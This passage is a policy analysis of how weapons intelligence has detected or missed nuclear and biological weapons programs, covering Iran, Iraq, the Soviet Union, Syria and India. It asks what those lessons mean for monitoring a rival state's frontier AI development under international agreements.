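# Tracking foreign AI development: where the comparison with weapons intelligence fails

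## What would it mean to track a rival's AI program the way weapons are tracked?

Weapons intelligence is one state's effort to judge what weapons another state has or is building, without relying on that state's word. Analysts use satellites, sensors, intercepted messages, published material and people with inside knowledge to reach judgments that a government can act on. Nuclear programs are the best-known subject. In the past few years, researchers have proposed international limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and several of them expect governments to check on one another partly by these same means. Whether that would work depends on what outsiders can see of a rival's AI program. To judge that, one needs to know how analysts assess a weapons program and how developers make AI models.

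### How analysts estimate a foreign weapons program

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, lists six kinds of collection in *What is Intelligence?*, including signals intelligence, which covers intercepted communications and electronic emissions, such as a call between two plant managers. Imagery comes from cameras and radar, and geospatial intelligence ties it to places and activities on the ground. Measurement and signature intelligence relies on physical traces. A *signature* is any trace of an activity that outsiders can detect, such as the seismic wave from an underground nuclear test. Open-source intelligence uses what anyone can read or buy, from newspapers to commercial databases.

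The sixth kind is *human intelligence*, which is information from people. According to ODNI, most of it comes from collectors who work openly, such as military attachés. For a hidden program, the relevant sources are recruited agents, defectors and informants, such as an engineer who leaves the country and describes an undeclared plant.

Arms controllers also use the term *national technical means* for a state's own satellites, sensors and intercepts, used without the consent of the state observed. The standard example is a satellite that counts missile silos. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) limits the term to such technology and treats human sources separately. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) extends it to whistleblowers, customs records and bank transactions. The narrower sense is more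 useful here because technical and human sources fail in different ways. For example, a net can hide a missile from a camera, but it doesn't stop the engineer who installed the missile from reporting it.

Intelligence collection yields fragments, and the most formal US product made from them is the National Intelligence Estimate. *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (Treverton 2013) describes the process from request to publication. A senior officer for the subject writes terms of reference, which set the questions, and an analyst writes a draft. Each agency reviews the draft separately, and then agency representatives go through it together line by line, which for Iran took several rounds of several days each. The collecting agencies assess the credibility of their own sources in writing. Finally, the agency heads approve the text and it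 goes to the president. The Iran estimate was 140 pages long and had 1,500 source notes.

In June 2007, the draft intelligence estimate on Iran largely repeated a 2005 judgment that Iran was determined to get nuclear weapons. Then, as the agencies began to analyze new information, the team reexamined the old evidence, considered whether Iran might have planted the new information, and added an annex of alternative explanations. In November they concluded that Iran had halted its weapons program in the fall of 2003. Analysts expressed "high confidence" in both the 2005 and 2007 judgments.

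Confidence describes the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment, separately from how likely the event is. An analyst with excellent sources inside a divided cabinet could have high confidence that the odds of a decision are even. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" as 95 to 99 percent, and it bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. It gives no such scale for confidence, and a research brief from the National Intelligence University found that agencies use the term inconsistently as a result. The Iran team defined the levels itself. High confidence generally meant that the information was good or that the question allowed a solid answer, moderate meant that the information was plausible and credibly sourced but short on corroboration, and low meant that it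 was fragmentary or doubtful. The team warned that even high-confidence judgments could be wrong.

The errors come in two kinds. A *miss* is a failure to detect a program that exists. Baker recounts that Iraq once came close to building nuclear weapons despite international inspections. A *false alarm* is a report of a program that does not exist or is harmless. This also happened with Iraq, where a presidential commission found that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their judgments about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war.

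### Five questions

In 2007, according to Treverton, policymakers wanted to know how worried they should be about Iran's nuclear activities. That involves several questions, and evidence that settles one may leave the others open. The table lists each question with the answer from the Iran estimate and the equivalent question for AI.

| Question | Iran, in the 2007 estimate | A rival's AI program |
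|---|---|---|
| Does a project exist? | Weapons work until fall 2003, then a halt (high confidence); no restart by mid-2007 (moderate) | Is anyone secretly building a model, or building one beyond an agreed limit? |
| How large is it? | Not yet enough home-produced fissile material for a weapon (high) | How many chips, and how many researchers? |
| What is it for? | Declared civil enrichment that Iran could also turn to weapons | A commercial product, a military tool, or both? |
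| How capable is its product? | Probably no weapon yet (moderate-to-high); enough highly enriched uranium for one probably feasible in 2010–2015 (moderate) | What can the finished model do in skilled hands? |
| What does its owner intend? | At least keeping the option open (moderate-to-high); whether Iran currently intended to build a weapon, unknown | Sell it, hold it back, use it against rivals? |

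*Fissile material* is the highly enriched uranium or plutonium needed to make a nuclear weapon. *Dual-use* describes anything that serves both civilian and military purposes. Uranium centrifuges are dual-use because the ones that make reactor fuel can also make fissile material for a bomb if they are arranged differently.

The reception of the Iran estimate shows how easily people conflate the five. Its first sentence dealt with whether a weapons program existed, and a footnote limited "program" to weapons design and covert uranium work, which excluded declared enrichment. But the sanctions were about declared enrichment, and how soon Iran could build a bomb would depend far more on its supply of fissile material than on weapon engineering. Treverton faults the key judgments for never spelling that out. Iran's president declared a "great victory", and President Bush saw momentum for new sanctions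 fade. The finding itself held up, and senior officials were still repeating it in early 2012.

The questions also differ in importance for nuclear weapons and AI. Whether a program exists is a serious puzzle when a government denies having a nuclear program. Leading AI developers advertise theirs, so for AI this question matters only for secret projects and secret parts of public ones. The question of capability is more serious for AI. The quantity of fissile material roughly limits the number of bombs a state can build, and even a crude bomb changes the state's position, so an analyst who knows the size of a nuclear program already knows much of what matters about its product. The size of an AI program has no such simple relationship to what its models can do.

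### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time, like those behind the leading chatbots. Building one requires specialised chips, a lot of data, algorithms (the methods a computer uses to learn from the data) and researchers to devise and improve those methods.

The chips sit by the thousand in data centers and supply *compute*, the computing power used to build or run AI. People measure it in chips or in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). Wasil and colleagues estimate that building each of the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10^25 operations. The H100, a widely used chip from the American firm Nvidia, can realistically sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need about 29 days. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s with the same computing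 power, so 1,000 chips that each run twice as fast as an H100 count as 2,000.

*Training* is the process that builds a model from data. A language model begins as an enormous set of more or less random numbers. The training program feeds it a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the next prediction a little better. The program repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on selected examples and on problems whose answers a computer can check. The resulting numbers are the *weights*. They fit in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model, so a thief who copies the file onto a few disks has the product of the whole effort. *Inference* is running the finished model, which happens each time a chatbot answers a user.

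A developer can build a better model by using more compute. It can also make an *algorithmic advance*, a method that yields more capability from the same compute, such as a training technique that matches last year's result with half the operations. A third route is *distillation*, training one model on the answers of another. A firm that asks a competitor's chatbot a million questions and trains its own model on the replies gains some of the competitor's capability without repeating the research.

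Developers test a model before release, and its score depends on how much effort they put into *elicitation*, the prompting, tools and further training that bring out its best performance. A model that fails a programming problem on the first try may solve it once it can run its own code and correct the errors. After testing, a developer may sell access while keeping the weights on its own servers, publish the weights for anyone to download, or use the model only in-house. In the last case, outsiders have no product to examine.

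### Why the comparison comes up, and where consent comes in

Agreements between rivals need a way to catch cheating. Baker argues that when checks are weak, a state has less to fear from breaking the rules, more reason to break them first in case the other side does, and a better chance of continuing to break them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) likewise holds that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether states can tell who is complying.

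The most demanding proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the early development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose capping the computation used in training, measured in FLOP, and checking the caps by tracking chips and how their owners use them. They would also prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. The research ban would be much harder to monitor than the training caps because research ideas, unlike chips, are not physical objects. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents checks that work between distrustful states as an alternative to military attack on a rival's projects. Scher and colleagues concede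 that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Wasil and colleagues give the most detailed account of the intelligence side. Of their ten methods, five need little or no access from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They also describe a way to evade each one, such as putting data centers underground, buying through shell companies, or making chips domestically. They compiled the list from existing literature and informal interviews and do not claim to have been systematic, so it shows which methods are conceivable but not how often any would catch a violator. Monitoring can serve deterrence as well as treaties. Some strategists want states to deter attempts at AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, which assumes that each state can see how far the other has got.

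Tracking of this kind differs from inspection by consent, in which a state lets foreigners into a site to count, measure and take samples. In practice the two support each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, receives tips about undeclared sites from national intelligence services. Treaties can also make satellite surveillance easier. Some US–Soviet treaties forbade the parties to jam satellites or spread nets over mobile missiles, but a rival that has signed no such treaty has no such obligations.

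Baker, the most cited optimist on this subject, argues that substantial preparation would reduce the challenges of verifying AI rules to a level that was managed in nuclear arms control. His argument covers training on large numbers of specialised chips, and it assumes that inspectors have access to those chips and that the chips have built-in verification mechanisms. It does not support the idea that satellites and spies would be enough by themselves.

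### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works usually justify the comparison by noting that both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, confer strategic advantage and could do harm on a vast scale. Both also lead to rivalry and secrecy. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) acknowledges that both depend on scarce inputs, since a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium and an advanced model needs advanced chips. According to the paper, the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power.

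Critics doubt that this helps much, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) disputes even the point about inputs. It argues that no state can withhold chips as it can withhold plutonium, because smugglers already move them, China can learn to make its own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. This is a strong objection to an export cartel. Tracking, though, depends on whether outsiders can find and count the chips, and a smuggled chip still needs electricity and cooling. A bigger problem for trackers is that chips emit no radiation and are harder to detect than uranium, as Hatz reports from the literature on controlling compute.

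Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use, while an AI system that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They overstate how clear the nuclear lines are. Iran's centrifuges could serve either purpose, and in the 2007 estimate analysts had to call the enrichment program civil while warning that it could serve a weapon. But they seem right about AI, which makes a program's purpose even harder to judge than it already is for nuclear analysts.

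AI Frontiers also argues that possessing a nuclear weapon has all-or-nothing value, while AI becomes more useful as its performance improves. If so, a tracker has to establish how good a rival's frontier model is as well as whether it exists. Hatz defends the analogy by arguing that such differences are instructive, since finding that a nuclear method would fail on AI also teaches us something. That is a fair reason to make the comparison, but it gives no reason to expect nuclear methods to work on AI.

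AI models are also harder to track than nuclear equipment because they can be copied. Reactors, fuel and centrifuges are bulky, and Klyman and Piliero note that their movement across borders is relatively easy to notice. A model's weights can cross a border as a file while the original stays in place. An inspector can discover that plutonium is missing by weighing the store, but checking that a model is still there won't reveal whether someone has stolen a copy.

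## What gave nuclear weapons programs away, and what hid them?

### The step no program can skip

Producing fissile material is the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon, according to Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and R. Scott Kemp in Physics Today (2008). A state can either make plutonium or *enrich* uranium. To make plutonium, it runs a reactor, which turns some of the uranium in the fuel into plutonium, then dissolves the spent fuel and extracts the plutonium (*reprocessing*). To enrich uranium, it raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from the natural 0.7 percent to around 90 percent. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for a first weapon. "One bomb's worth" below means either amount.

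Making even a small amount of weapons material takes a lot of industry. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) gives the example of an enrichment plant that turns 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium into 4 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, so one bomb's worth takes more than six tons. Ten bombs a year would take 40 to 80 tons, along with chemical works and mines that satellites can photograph. Even an experienced state would need at least several hundred people. South Africa's secret program, which produced six bombs, reportedly employed 1,000 people in total, but never more than 300 at once.

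The later steps are much easier to hide. In MIT News' *Explained* (2018), Kemp says a team with enough material could assemble a device in an office building or even a big kitchen. A house-sized building could hold hundreds of finished weapons, according to the National Academies. Their radiation is easy to shield, and a detector has to be within about 100 meters to pick up even an unshielded weapon.

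Production records don't fully solve this problem. After South Africa dismantled its bombs, it gave the IAEA the records of its enrichment plant and let inspectors interview the staff. The inspectors recalculated the plant's output day by day, but their result was still uncertain by almost 25 kilograms, enough for one bomb. That program was small, and the government cooperated. The National Academies judged that the United States and Russia could each hide enough material for several hundred weapons without auditors noticing a discrepancy. Outsiders therefore have the best chance of catching a secret program while it is still producing material.

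### Big buildings, heat and krypton

The first enrichment plants were hard to hide. *Gaseous diffusion* pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers, and molecules containing uranium-235 pass through slightly more easily because they are lighter. Each stage raises the ratio of uranium-235 to other uranium by a factor of at most 1.004, so a plant needs thousands of stages, with large compressors to push the gas through them. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had 44 acres under a single roof and employed about 12,000 people at its peak. By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to Kemp, quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025).

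Most of that electricity ends up as heat. Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, tested whether a civilian satellite could detect it, using two thermal images of the Portsmouth plant in Ohio, one from 1991 and one from 1994. The plant's three main buildings, which cover 11 to 13 hectares each, stood out in both images, even though each pixel covered 120 by 120 meters. He calculated that the machinery typically keeps the roofs at least 10 to 15 °C warmer than the air outside. Between the two dates, the operators had shut down most of the stages in one building. That building looked cooler than its neighbors in the later image, but the data were too uncertain to be conclusive.

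The method also has practical weaknesses. A wind of 15 miles an hour could lower the apparent roof temperature by about 15 °C. Bernstein found about 200 archived images of the plant, but only 50 were usable because the rest were cloudy, corrupted or unviewable. An owner could try to hide the heat. Bernstein concluded that thermal images could prompt an inspection but could not verify a treaty on their own.

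Analysts can also find a plant without knowing how much it produces. US intelligence identified the diffusion plant at Lanzhou two years before China's first test in 1964, but underestimated its capacity and judged that it would not be operational for another three years. The uranium in China's first bomb came from Lanzhou.

Plutonium production gives off heat too. A reactor that makes ten bombs' worth of plutonium a year produces about 250 megawatts of heat, which the National Academies compare to the output of a small city. It has to release this heat into air or water, where analysts can look for it with infrared satellites. In 1986, the United States confirmed that North Korea's first plutonium reactor had started up when satellites detected steam rising from its cooling tower. The National Academies considered it "practically impossible" to hide plutonium production.

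When a reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel, it releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is hard to trap because it barely reacts with anything. The National Academies describe a 1999 study by an IAEA group, which estimated that a continuous sampler could detect the krypton from a small plant more than 100 kilometers downwind in stable weather. A network of 26 stations would have a high probability of detecting such a plant wherever a state could plausibly build one within a million-square-kilometer area of the Middle East.

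Later work is less optimistic. Krypton-85 has a half-life of 10.7 years, so the gas from decades of military and commercial reprocessing is still in the air. *Characterizing the Global Krypton Background* (Schöppner, Walker and Glaser, 2015) puts the background in the Northern Hemisphere at about 1.5 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per cubic meter. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* warns that this background quickly masks the releases of a small plant at an unknown location. Fixed stations would have to be close together to detect such a plant, although the panel thinks large numbers of air samples from random places might work instead. A careful operator can also freeze the krypton out of the exhaust.

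### The first Soviet test

A nuclear explosion is the most conspicuous sign of a weapons program. On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, in Kazakhstan, without announcing it. Over the following days and weeks, American and British weather aircraft drew air through special paper filters and picked up radioactive particles, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Fission products decay at known rates, so chemists could use the proportions that remained in the debris to estimate roughly when the fission had happened. The analysis could also distinguish an explosion from a reactor leak, because a bomb creates these products all at once, while a reactor builds them up over months.

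Even with this evidence, some senior US officials did not believe, or did not want to believe, that the American monopoly was over. They accepted it only after seeing corroborating intelligence.

The first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, came earlier than American officials had expected. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, US intelligence agencies had given 1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, predicted that it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never build one. The Jewish Policy Center, an advocacy group that is very critical of the agencies, says that only six weeks before the test the agencies still thought a Soviet bomb was at least two years away.

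But the agencies had learned of the program soon after the war, and by 1948 they had identified the plants that went on to make the first Soviet fissile material. They drew on many sources, from technical collection to published literature. So they knew the project existed and what it was for, but had a poor estimate of how close it was to a bomb.

Vince Houghton's *The Nuclear Spies*, as Jackson summarizes it in *Book Review Roundtable*, argues that the wartime intelligence effort against the German bomb project succeeded because Groves controlled all of it, and that the effort against the Soviet Union failed because it was less centralized. That may be part of the reason, but a better-organized agency would still have had to guess how fast Soviet engineers could work, and Soviet spies inside the American project had sped up their work.

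States later moved most of their tests underground, which keeps most of the fallout out of the air. An underground explosion still sends out seismic waves, but analysts have to distinguish them from those of an earthquake. Radioactive xenon leaking from the test can settle which it was, and the technology for detecting it is highly developed. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty provides for 80 air-sampling stations. Xenon-133 has a half-life of only 5.2 days, so it doesn't build up in the atmosphere over the years as krypton-85 does, and a trace of it points to a recent release.

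A test is therefore good evidence of what a state can do, but it comes at the end of the effort, and some states do without one. South Africa, for example, built six bombs without a confirmed test. The Modern War Institute doubts that AI will offer even this late signal. It expects no equivalent of the paper filters when a rival first deploys a superintelligence, and thinks other states will probably recognize it slowly, as evidence accumulates.

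### How the centrifuge weakened detection

The signatures of enrichment changed with the technology. A gas centrifuge is a hollow cylinder that spins a uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules press outward against the wall, and a circulating flow carries them to one end of the cylinder and the lighter ones to the other. Each machine handles very little gas, so operators link large numbers of them into cascades. But a centrifuge separates far better than a diffusion stage and needs far less energy.

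Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in *separative work units*. Suppose a plant splits a mass F of feed into a mass P of product and a mass W of waste, in which the fractions of uranium-235 are x_F, x_P and x_W. The separative work is then

P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)].

For a product of 90 percent uranium-235 and waste of 0.35 percent, this comes to about 180 units per kilogram of product, or 4,500 units for one bomb's worth. Bernstein says diffusion uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit, so ten bombs' worth a year would take about 108 million kilowatt-hours, a constant draw of 12 megawatts. The National Academies estimate that a centrifuge plant with the same output would draw about 300 kilowatts, or one-fortieth as much. Bernstein estimates a smaller saving, a factor of ten. By either estimate, the centrifuge plant needs no more power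 than many commercial buildings.

The table compares the two technologies, using figures from Physics Today, Bernstein and the National Academies.

| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuge |
|---|---|---|
| Separation factor per stage | At most 1.004 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Stages to weapon grade | About 4,000 (Portsmouth) | 30 to 40 |
| Floor area | Three buildings of 11–13 hectares (Portsmouth, a very large plant) | About 1 hectare for ten bombs' worth a year |
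| Power per square meter | About 10,000 watts | About 160 watts |
| Power for ten bombs' worth a year | About 12 megawatts | About 0.3 megawatts |
| Releases of uranium | Much larger in routine operation | 0.01 to 1 gram a year from a plant making one bomb's worth |

A smaller plant is even easier to hide. Kemp writes, in a passage quoted in the 2025 blog post, that a centrifuge plant big enough to supply one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator, and cost perhaps $20 million in 2014. Physics Today compares the power density of a typical plant to that of a food services facility and concludes that infrared imaging cannot detect it. Gas leaks are also hard to detect. Most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so a small leak lets air in rather than uranium out, and the traces that do escape are undetectable beyond a few kilometers. The 26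 stations that could detect a reprocessing plant across much of the Middle East could detect a centrifuge plant in only a tiny fraction of that area.

Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, reports that nobody had yet deployed a robust system for detecting nuclear activities from their traces in the environment. He attributes this to high costs, the limits of the detectors, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about the signals. He has since proposed placing cheap solar-powered sensors all over a country to detect uranyl fluoride, a dust that comes only from uranium processing. It forms when the uranium gas used in enrichment escapes and reacts with moisture in the air. Weather data could then help trace the dust back to a few buildings. But the sensors would have to be extraordinarily sensitive, and in 2018 they did not exist.

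Centrifuge technology is also within reach of far more states than gaseous diffusion was. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled parts. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British studies.

Iran kept its centrifuge program largely out of public view for about 15 years. It received its first centrifuge blueprints and components in 1987, and an Iranian opposition group revealed its plant at Natanz in August 2002. Some evidence of a secret centrifuge program had emerged by 1995. Once IAEA inspectors got access, they wiped surfaces with filter paper and found particles of highly enriched uranium. Such sampling works very well once inspectors know where to look, but it is not much use for finding hidden sites.

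The operators of a known civilian enrichment plant can also begin making weapon-grade uranium within days by feeding the plant's low-enriched uranium back into the same machines. A plant large enough to fuel one commercial reactor could make enough for dozens of bombs a year.

Intelligence agencies can still detect centrifuge programs by other means. US intelligence identified Pakistan's secret plant at Kahuta early on, and information about the black-market network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan exposed Libya's program. These programs need parts, suppliers and trained people, all of which leave traces. But a satellite that could find Oak Ridge would need some hint of where to look to find a centrifuge hall.

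### What the failures turned on

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was secretly enriching uranium by electromagnetic separation. In this method, magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones curve more sharply. The United States had used it during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient. Even in 2005, the National Academies considered it highly unlikely that a state would choose such a technology for secret enrichment unless it couldn't get centrifuges. Iraq's own centrifuge effort began only in 1987 and struggled at first.

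US intelligence saw considerable evidence of an Iraqi nuclear buildup in the 1980s but underestimated its extent, as inspections after the 1991 Gulf War showed. IAEA inspectors had missed it too, although some of the secret work took place alongside facilities they visited. *Uranium Signatures*, a reference page on the GlobalSecurity website, suggests that waste heat from Iraq's electromagnetic plant at Al-Tarmiya might well have been observable once the plant was operating, but the war came before it had run at full scale. The program's extent therefore went undetected partly because of an assumption about which technology a state would choose, and partly because a plant under construction doesn't yet give off the heat that would identify it.

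Timing also mattered in Syria. Syria built its plutonium reactor in a disguised building in the desert near the Euphrates and had not started it up when Israel bombed it in September 2007, so there was no reactor heat to detect. The Jewish Policy Center says that Israeli intelligence about the reactor "blindsided" the Bush administration. Syria was already building the reactor when the National Academies wrote in 2005 that a state could hardly hide one. Their argument about waste heat was sound, but it applies only to a running reactor.

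India's case was different because its nuclear program was well known. US intelligence had identified the relevant facilities and knew that India could test at any time, but the first test, in May 1974, still came as a surprise. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of American, British and West German estimates, reports that in 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee promised policymakers six months' warning of a nuclear test in the atmosphere and longer for a full-scale underground one. The committee added that India could probably prepare a mere demonstration at short notice and conceal it for some time. It never gave that warning, but by December 1973 it had correctly written that India was well placed to test and might do so under the label of peaceful explosives.

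In May 1998 India tested again, and US intelligence again failed to see it coming. In 1995, American diplomats had used satellite evidence to press India to call off a test, so this time its engineers took care to hide their preparations from the satellites. American analysts also underestimated how seriously the new Indian government took its promise to make the country a nuclear power. Both surprises were possible because a few people could decide to test and do so quickly at an existing site.

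Analysts made the opposite mistake about Iraq in 2002. Iraq had been trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, and most US intelligence agencies concluded that it wanted them for centrifuges. Experts at the Department of Energy disagreed, correctly judging that the tubes were a better match for artillery rockets. Better sensors would not have prevented the mistake, because the agencies had correctly detected the purchases. They misjudged the purpose because the tubes were dual-use and most analysts already believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

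### How often were the estimates right?

Individual cases can give a skewed picture because people remember the failures. The National Academies reviewed the US record country by country and found that, in every known case, US intelligence learned of a foreign weapons program relatively early and well before the state had a device. They acknowledge that estimates of dates and numbers of weapons were often inaccurate. The review could not include programs that nobody discovered, which weakens the finding. It also predates the exposure of Syria's reactor.

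Several researchers have counted the estimates more systematically, and their results seem to conflict. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper, examined 16 of the 25 states that are thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that the United States had overestimated their programs much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right, and attributed this mainly to policy-related causes and less to culture, organization and institutions. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published a journal article under almost the same title in 2014.

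Miller (2021) judges US intelligence more favorably. He examined close to 200 US assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966, and nearly 80 percent of those he could test were correct. The agencies were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s but highly accurate in the 1960s, and he attributes the improvement to learning from early failures.

Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, gives an even more favorable assessment. He calculates from archives and declassified documents that US and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while those of continental European agencies were wrong half the time. He also finds that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, the reverse of the pattern in *Misunderestimation*.

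The studies probably conflict partly because each author counts different things. Analysts who correctly report every year that a country isn't building a bomb add a success each time, but a study of states that did try to build one won't include those successes. Miller also scored judgments of intentions rather than of technical progress. These differences don't explain why the studies disagree about the usual direction of the error, so it would be unwise to assume that nuclear analysts habitually either exaggerate or underestimate.

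For AI, the conditions under which estimates went wrong matter more than their overall accuracy. Bollfrass found that estimates were less accurate for larger and more complex programs, and that collecting more information did not seem to compensate. They were also less accurate for programs that relied heavily on imports, even though foreign purchases would seem easy to track. Estimates were more accurate where IAEA inspections were stricter. AI programs are large and complex, many depend on foreign chips, and no inspectors visit them. A few dozen nuclear programs are weak evidence for a general rule, but judging by them, AI looks like one of the harder cases to estimate.

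Proposals that rely on national technical means should therefore be based on how well intelligence agencies have actually performed. The United States knew where the main Soviet plants were and still misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by about four years. An AI agreement that depends on knowing within months how far a rival has got would need much better intelligence than that.

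## Why were biological weapons programs harder to find?

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins to kill or injure people, animals or plants. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing, testing or transferring them (University of Maryland presentation, 2013). The Soviet Union joined the treaty but built a huge secret program, and Iraq built a smaller one in the 1980s. Foreign intelligence agencies underestimated both. In 2002, however, US agencies reported a thriving Iraqi program that no longer existed.

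### Few traces, and most of them innocent

To make an agent such as anthrax, workers put a small sample of the bacterium in a fermenter, a tank where it multiplies by feeding on a nutrient mixture called *growth medium*. They separate the cells from the liquid and may dry and mill them into particles fine enough to inhale. Then they fill bombs, warheads or sprayers.

Ordinary industries use almost all of this equipment, and satellite photographs of a brewery would not reveal what was growing in its tanks. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council sent inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to disarm Iraq. According to a United Nations report (1995), they had to monitor about 80 sites for biological work alone, including hospital and university laboratories, vaccine plants, breweries and distilleries. By 1998 a team of 11 was tracking 1,335 tagged pieces of equipment, according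 to the Federation of American Scientists page *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*.

A state doesn't need to keep a stockpile of biological weapons, because it can grow a new one from a vial. Iraq destroyed its biological weapons after the Gulf War but kept a production plant and the people who knew how to run it. The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. A count of biological stocks is therefore a poor guide to what a state could have a few months later, unlike a count of fissile material.

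Testing does not give a biological program away either, because a cloud of germs sends out no seismic waves and leaves no radioactive debris for foreign aircraft to collect. The Soviet military held outdoor tests on an island in the Aral Sea. A general later said that crews there set off small bombs and measured the clouds. But much of the testing can also take place indoors, on animals behind air filters.

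### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In November 1969, President Nixon ended the US biological weapons program. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) recounts that the Soviet government decided at about the same time to build a large new one. Soviet leaders had no good way of confirming that the Americans had stopped, and the United States had made this harder by running a disinformation campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied it had a secret program. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas think the campaign may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the American program never ended, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes their book.

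The Soviet program had five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The civilian sites worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the health and agriculture ministries, and Biopreparat, a supposed pharmaceutical enterprise that the government set up in the mid-1970s. Biopreparat employed several thousand scientists and technicians.

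The best clue outsiders got was an accident in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, where at least 68 people died of anthrax in April and May 1979. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) uses declassified documents to trace how the news got out. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed a vague report in October 1979, and more detailed reports followed in early 1980. US analysts recognized signs of the emergency in satellite images and intercepts from the previous spring only after these reports led them to look more carefully. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and learned that the Soviet defense minister had visited.

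The March 1980 *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, which the State Department later published, concluded that an accident at the military site had caused the outbreak. All the participating agencies except the State Department also thought it highly probable that the site still had an active weapons program. The State Department accepted that the accident involved weapons stocks but did not think the evidence showed current production.

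Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat. Their claim was hard to refute because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and animals had reportedly died before people did. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence. He doubted the agencies' account, partly because most of the evidence for it came second-hand from Soviet doctors. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk also told Meselson he had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988, after Soviet scientists presented autopsy data in the United States, Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible".

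The question stayed open until 1992, when President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible and let Meselson's team visit the city. Autopsy slides showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most of them had been in a narrow zone running downwind from the military site to the southern edge of the city, and livestock had died farther along the same line. Later information pointed to a maintenance crew that had failed to replace an air filter.

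So the US agencies were right about the leak, but wrong about some of the medical details. Because the deaths continued for nearly two months, they assumed that the later victims must have eaten infected meat. But old studies showed that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause illness.

Even the visit did not settle what the site was for. Meselson estimated that between a few milligrams and a gram of spores had escaped, which could have come from the defensive research the treaty allows. US analysts thought pounds of spores must have escaped. Debris from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 was enough to rule out a reactor accident, but scientists with autopsy slides and a map of the victims at Sverdlovsk still disagreed about the size of the leak by a factor of hundreds or more.

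### What the defectors added

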